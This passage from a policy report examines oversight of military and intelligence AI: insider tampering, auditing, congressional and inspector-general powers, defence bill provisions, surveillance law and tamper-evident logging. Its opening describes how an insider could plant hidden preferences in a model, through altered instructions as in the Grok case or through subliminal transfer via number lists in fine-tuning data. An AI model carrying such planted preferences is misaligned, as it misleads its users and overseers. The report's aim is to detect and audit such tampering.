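The agency in that example meant no harm, but an insider might. An engineer at a developer, a contractor who labels data, or an official who writes instructions can each plant a preference in the model. Unlike an outside attacker, they may also know which tests the model has to pass.

In the clearest public case, Grok began in May 2025 to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to xAI, someone had changed the model's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were out of place. Had the change applied only to questions about South Africa, they might have taken the answers as normal. xAI then published Grok's instructions and promised to review changes more closely.

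Preferences in the weights are harder to find than written instructions because nobody can read them directly. They can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent before, although the lists never mentioned owls. The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different original models. An insider could perhaps use this method to pass on a preference for one contractor or ally, and a reviewer would be unlikely to notice because every line of the training data would contain only numbers.

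The best way to find such preferences is to test the model on matched questions. An auditor could take 200 reports of troop movements, swap the names of two countries and count how often the model calls each version threatening. If it does so 140 times for one country and 100 times for the other, the names alone account for the difference. The difference could come from tampering, but it may also reflect the countries' records, which are real evidence about their intentions. The auditor would then know which training records to request, and could ask who approved them.

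## Who checks the agencies when data and tests are secret

An auditor can easily run that comparison on a model that anyone can use. On a classified network, outsiders may lack the data, the model, the test questions and the result all at once. Usually, access to one of these can make up for the lack of another. When CAISI stopped publishing its results, for example, researchers could still download DeepSeek's models and test them with their own questions. They can't do that with the models inside Maven, so the public depends on overseers who can see the classified material and don't answer to the officials they are checking.

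### What the overseers can demand

The main American overseers have considerable powers on paper.

| Overseer | What it can demand | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Testimony, documents, and regular reports written into law | A subpoena normally needs the support of the party that runs the committee |
| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records, and documents or testimony from contractors | The defence secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must be told |
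| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | Agency records, for which it can sue | The president can exempt records of foreign intelligence work |
| Operational test office | Test data from inside the Pentagon, and a say over test plans for major programmes | Its director works for the defence secretary |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that somebody has brought | The plaintiff must show harm, and the government can withhold state secrets |

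Individual members of Congress can do little more than ask agencies questions. On 9 February 2026, six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth about his plan to bring Grok into the Pentagon's network, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). SpaceX, already a defence contractor, had just bought Grok's developer. The senators asked whether the department had compared Grok with other models, and whether it had reviewed reports that the chatbot had denied the Holocaust and produced fake sexual images. They also asked what safeguards protected service members' data, and whether X or any other company could read the department's prompts, outputs and logs.

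The question about prompts is probably the most important one in the letter. An officer who asks about a road junction reveals that the army is interested in it, even if the model's answer is useless. A contractor reading such prompts could learn which of its rivals' products the department was considering. The senators wanted answers by 2 March but couldn't compel them because their party didn't control the committees. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

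Inspectors general can do much more than send a letter, but they can be fired. President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the firings broke the law but didn't reinstate anyone. The office still published a critical report in December 2025 on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal before strikes in Yemen. Hegseth had declined an interview, and Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the investigators relied on the copy published by The Atlantic, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. An inquiry into Maven would have the same problem if nobody had kept the prompts, and it would have no outside copy to rely on.

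The GAO is better at finding gaps in management than at judging a particular model. In 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and hadn't properly defined its AI workforce. House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half in 2025, but Congress kept it roughly level. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would, according to the committee's summary, have the GAO study whistleblower protections in the Pentagon and review how the department uses nondisclosure agreements. Neither task is specifically about AI, but both are relevant to it because an analyst who notices that Maven's summaries leave out doubts may be the only person in a position to report it.

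The operational test office has the most relevant job, finding out whether equipment works in realistic conditions, but it has also had the deepest cuts. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would remove duplicate work and save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some work may well have been duplicated, but AI gives these testers more to do, because each new model or camera angle can change the results.

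Courts can reveal facts that no agency would have published. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's lack of control over a model it has delivered comes from Judge Lin's ruling. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had named it publicly, but most people affected by secret systems never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to warrantless surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

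### The Super Intelligence Office

Overseers also need to know whom to question. After the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, its website lost most of its information about who does what. Earlier versions had listed other officials besides Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's programme director and that several other senior posts were empty. The department wouldn't confirm this.

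Savan Kong, formerly the department's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Before the rebranding, the department was willing to name the people who manage targeting software. It could argue that naming them exposes them to foreign spies, but it could still publish a list of posts and their duties without names. The new title doesn't change any legal duties, which still apply under the old term "artificial intelligence".

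### What the defence bills require

Congress sets most of its rules for military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill it passes every year. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the current law, which has a whole subtitle on AI. Section 1533 is the most relevant part. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models, with these deadlines:

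- 1 June 2026: establish the team.
- 1 June 2027: finish a standard framework for the assessments.
- 1 January 2028: assess the department's major AI systems.

These dates are late for software whose underlying models changed within months in 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that Congress also set no minimum performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They have some sympathy for this, since accuracy thresholds written into law would soon be out of date. The Pentagon must at least brief the defence committees within 30 days of each important milestone, so members can ask questions before 2028.

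The definition of a "major" system is a bigger problem. It covers systems with at least 500 users a year, and excludes those used only for research or testing. Maven qualifies, with over 100,000 users. But a specialised model that helps 20 officers choose targets would not, even though its mistakes could kill more people than those of a widely used chatbot that drafts leave policies. A threshold based on how much harm a system could do to people would make more sense.

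The head of the Pentagon's AI office, which runs Maven, leads the assessment team. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, also assigns the team to enable "rapid development or procurement" of models. The same official is therefore responsible for getting models out quickly and for overseeing assessments that might delay them. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) links the section to another project, ordered by the administration's AI Action Plan, to create a common standard for AI assurance across the intelligence agencies. A shared standard could help, but someone would still have to apply it.

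Other sections of the law have similar strengths and gaps. Section 1535 created a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI, whose report is due on 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and as of 30 June Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it existed. Section 1061 is better designed. It gives the Pentagon 30 days after waiving its normal review of an autonomous weapon to send the defence committees an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary. But it doesn't require an update if the waiver lasts longer than planned.

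Congress has also banned intelligence officers from telling suppliers to alter models to favour particular viewpoints, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*. The ban applies only to the intelligence agencies, which leaves out most of the Pentagon, and it is hard to enforce without a record of the changes officials requested.

The Senate committee's draft for 2027, finished on 10 June, went further. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous system, and that the system keep records of its target selection. The test office would check performance against "adaptive adversaries", and those tests could include the plywood launchers and false reports described earlier. A central repository would collect failures and near misses, so that a unit in the Pacific could learn about a mistake made in the Gulf. The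 draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. The committee also wanted a study of whether personnel lose essential skills when they rely on AI.

The House draft was less detailed and gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying the responsible human commander. Such drafts can change considerably before they become law. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, another on an alternative testing route for some programmes, and a third that sets up a pilot of automated tools for securing the data in AI systems.

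A separate proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make suppliers with AI deals worth at least $100 million report more to the Pentagon. They would have to disclose who can access their weights and training, and certify every 90 days that their information was still correct (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material.

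This would help catch a thief or saboteur at a supplier, but all the information goes to the Pentagon. If the department itself edits a model's instructions so that summaries leave out civilian deaths, the supplier may not know, and the bill's reporting rules concern the supplier's security practices.

### Section 702 and purchased data

Overseers are also supposed to protect Americans from their own intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. When Americans write to or phone those targets, their communications end up in the same database, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans this affects. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continued under earlier approvals from the surveillance court.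 The court reviews the programme's rules but doesn't choose its targets.

Executive Order 12333 allows the agencies to collect whole datasets overseas without a named target or a judge's approval. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Agencies may search and share this material only under rules that assume people will be reading it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, by an author at the Brennan Center, argues that language models weaken these rules even when everyone formally follows them.

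Agencies face a five-year limit on keeping most information about Americans, but can keep a message longer if a senior official certifies in writing that it has intelligence value. A model can draft these certifications in bulk. An official who received 10,000 in a 40-hour week would have about 14 seconds for each, and would probably sign most of them.

Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must request it, and the agency logs the request. A model might work out the name from the person's job, travel and friends, without a request or a log entry. The evidence comes from experiments on public data, in which models re-identified some of the people in a set of redacted interviews. A wrong guess could lead agencies to investigate the wrong person.

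The argument about searches is the most convincing. The rules on searching Section 702 data for Americans apply when an analyst enters a name, email address or other identifier. A language model matches text by meaning, so an analyst could ask who is organising a protest and receive a particular woman's messages without typing her name. The log would contain an innocent-looking question but no search for an American. The surveillance court had already called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" when agents were using ordinary search terms. Any decision the court has made about AI remains classified.

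A related problem is that the government can buy data without intercepting anything. Data brokers sell records of people's movements, browsing and purchases, mostly gathered by phone apps. Military buyers have included Special Operations Command, which reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of location history. In June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods. Agencies say these rulings don't apply when they buy records rather than compel a company to provide them.

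Older software linked such records by matching names or phone numbers. A language model can also link them by what people write and how they write it, and can infer their politics from text that never mentions a party. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by the same author, warns that an analyst could ask a model who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views. During the Vietnam War, the Army used some 1,500 agents to watch protesters and civil rights groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A small office could now do the same with a language model and a broker's data.

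The government says that none of this amounts to mass domestic surveillance. It argues that law and Pentagon policy already forbid such surveillance, that purchases are voluntary transactions, and that Section 702 targets foreigners. Faster analysis of foreigners' messages could also help the agencies find plots sooner. The presidential memorandum of 5 June requires national security AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but it gives no details and also rescinded the Biden administration's limits on AI. A replacement framework was due in September.

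The government's account may be largely right as a description of current law, though courts haven't settled whether the location rulings cover purchases. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require warrants for some purchased data, but the Senate never took it up. The legal definition doesn't resolve the practical objection, because a person's movements reveal the same things whether an agency bought the records or demanded them.

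The Brennan Center author goes too far in arguing that nobody can reliably trace a model's statements back to sources. That is true of what a model learned in training, but not of documents it retrieved. The author accepts that retrieval might help but fairly calls it unproven for intelligence work.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, used to examine such questions and published detailed reviews of Section 702. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without the quorum it needs to begin new work.

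### Designs for accountable access

One remedy is to have a separate body evaluate the model instead of the agency that wants to use it. This would catch faults that an agency overlooks because it needs the tool. The Pentagon's AI office faces that temptation with Maven, as does the NSA with hacking models. Separate evaluation means paying for a second team of experts and a second secure site. The strongest objection is that the best testers work for the agencies that use the models. The NSA could still supply the hardest questions, as long as somebody else ran the test and made the decision.

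Evaluators also need funding that is separate from the agencies they evaluate. The operational test office is already separate from Maven, but both belong to the Pentagon, and Hegseth halved the test office's staff with a memo. An evaluator whose budget came directly from Congress would be harder to punish for an unwelcome result.

Cleared auditors from outside government could catch mistakes that a whole department shares. If 2 percent of the records in a target database were wrong, an auditor who checked 150 at random against recent images would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At an hour per record, that is about four weeks' work for one person, which is very little compared with the harm of a strike on a school. Getting clearances takes longer, as Anthropic waited 18 months for permission to handle secret material. Every new auditor is also another person who could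 leak it.

The agency under audit may control the auditor's clearance. A firm that needs that clearance for its other contracts will hesitate to write a harsh report. A court or a congressional committee could choose the auditors instead, and require written reasons before anyone revoked their access. This has some precedent, since the surveillance court already appoints cleared outside lawyers to argue in some cases.

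Logs would make the other checks much easier. A useful entry would record the question, the documents retrieved, the model's version, its instructions, its answer and what the officer did next. Auditors could then detect an unauthorised change of instructions like the one at xAI. They could also see when a vague question had returned an American's emails, which a log of search terms misses. If 100,000 Maven users each asked 50 questions a day, at 20 kilobytes per entry, the log would grow by 100 gigabytes daily. Storing that much is cheap, but nobody could read it all, so auditors would need random samples and searches for particular problems.

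An agency could still edit its own log. To prevent that, software can chain the entries together, using the hashes described earlier:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the hash function, and each new hash depends on the entry and the previous hash. Every evening, an outside body would receive only the latest hash, which would reveal nothing about the questions. If somebody later changed an entry from March, every hash after it would change too, and the log would no longer match the hashes the outside body had received. The chain can't prove that staff logged every question, so auditors would also have to submit test questions and check that they appeared in the log.

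Such a log would be a very attractive target, because it would contain everything officers wanted to know, and a foreign spy could learn from it what they didn't know. Splitting the log by compartment would limit the damage but make it harder to notice a problem that crosses compartments. These drawbacks seem worth accepting, since without a log an investigator has to reconstruct a decision from memories and anonymous accounts, as with the unreleased review of the Minab strike.

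Public summaries would address failures that insiders have come to tolerate. The Pentagon could publish yearly figures for Maven's false alarms and missed targets, the number of serious incidents, and the dates it replaced a model. Details could follow after two or three years. Staff would have to review the material for secrets, and some of the figures would embarrass the department. The more serious objection is that an enemy could use the figures. If the Pentagon announced that detection falls to 30 percent in fog, an enemy would know to move its launchers in fog.

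Delaying publication of the results broken down by weather would reduce that risk while still letting the public see whether performance was improving overall. An agency might also choose measures that make a system look better than it is, such as overall accuracy for a detector of rare targets. Congress or an outside evaluator should therefore choose the measures before the results come in. Agencies already publish regular statistics on Section 702, including the number of targets, so a secret programme can evidently release some figures and continue to operate.

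Finally, developers need a way to challenge a finding. In the earlier invented example, a model whose true success rate was below the government's threshold had an 18 percent chance of crossing it by luck. If the developer could demand a second test with fresh tasks, the chance of crossing it both times would be about 3 percent. An appeal could also expose a faulty question, or an official using a security finding to punish a company. The agency would have to show the disputed tasks to some of the developer's staff with security clearances and then retire those tasks, because the company could train later models on them.

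Ordinary courts are too slow for most of these disputes. Anthropic waited more than five months for its first full ruling. A small panel with security clearances could decide within two weeks and give written reasons, while the restriction on the model stayed in force. Critics could reasonably object that companies would appeal only findings that hurt them, so nobody would contest a mistake that let a dangerous model through. To catch such mistakes, the panel would also need to order repeat tests for a random sample of the models that passed.
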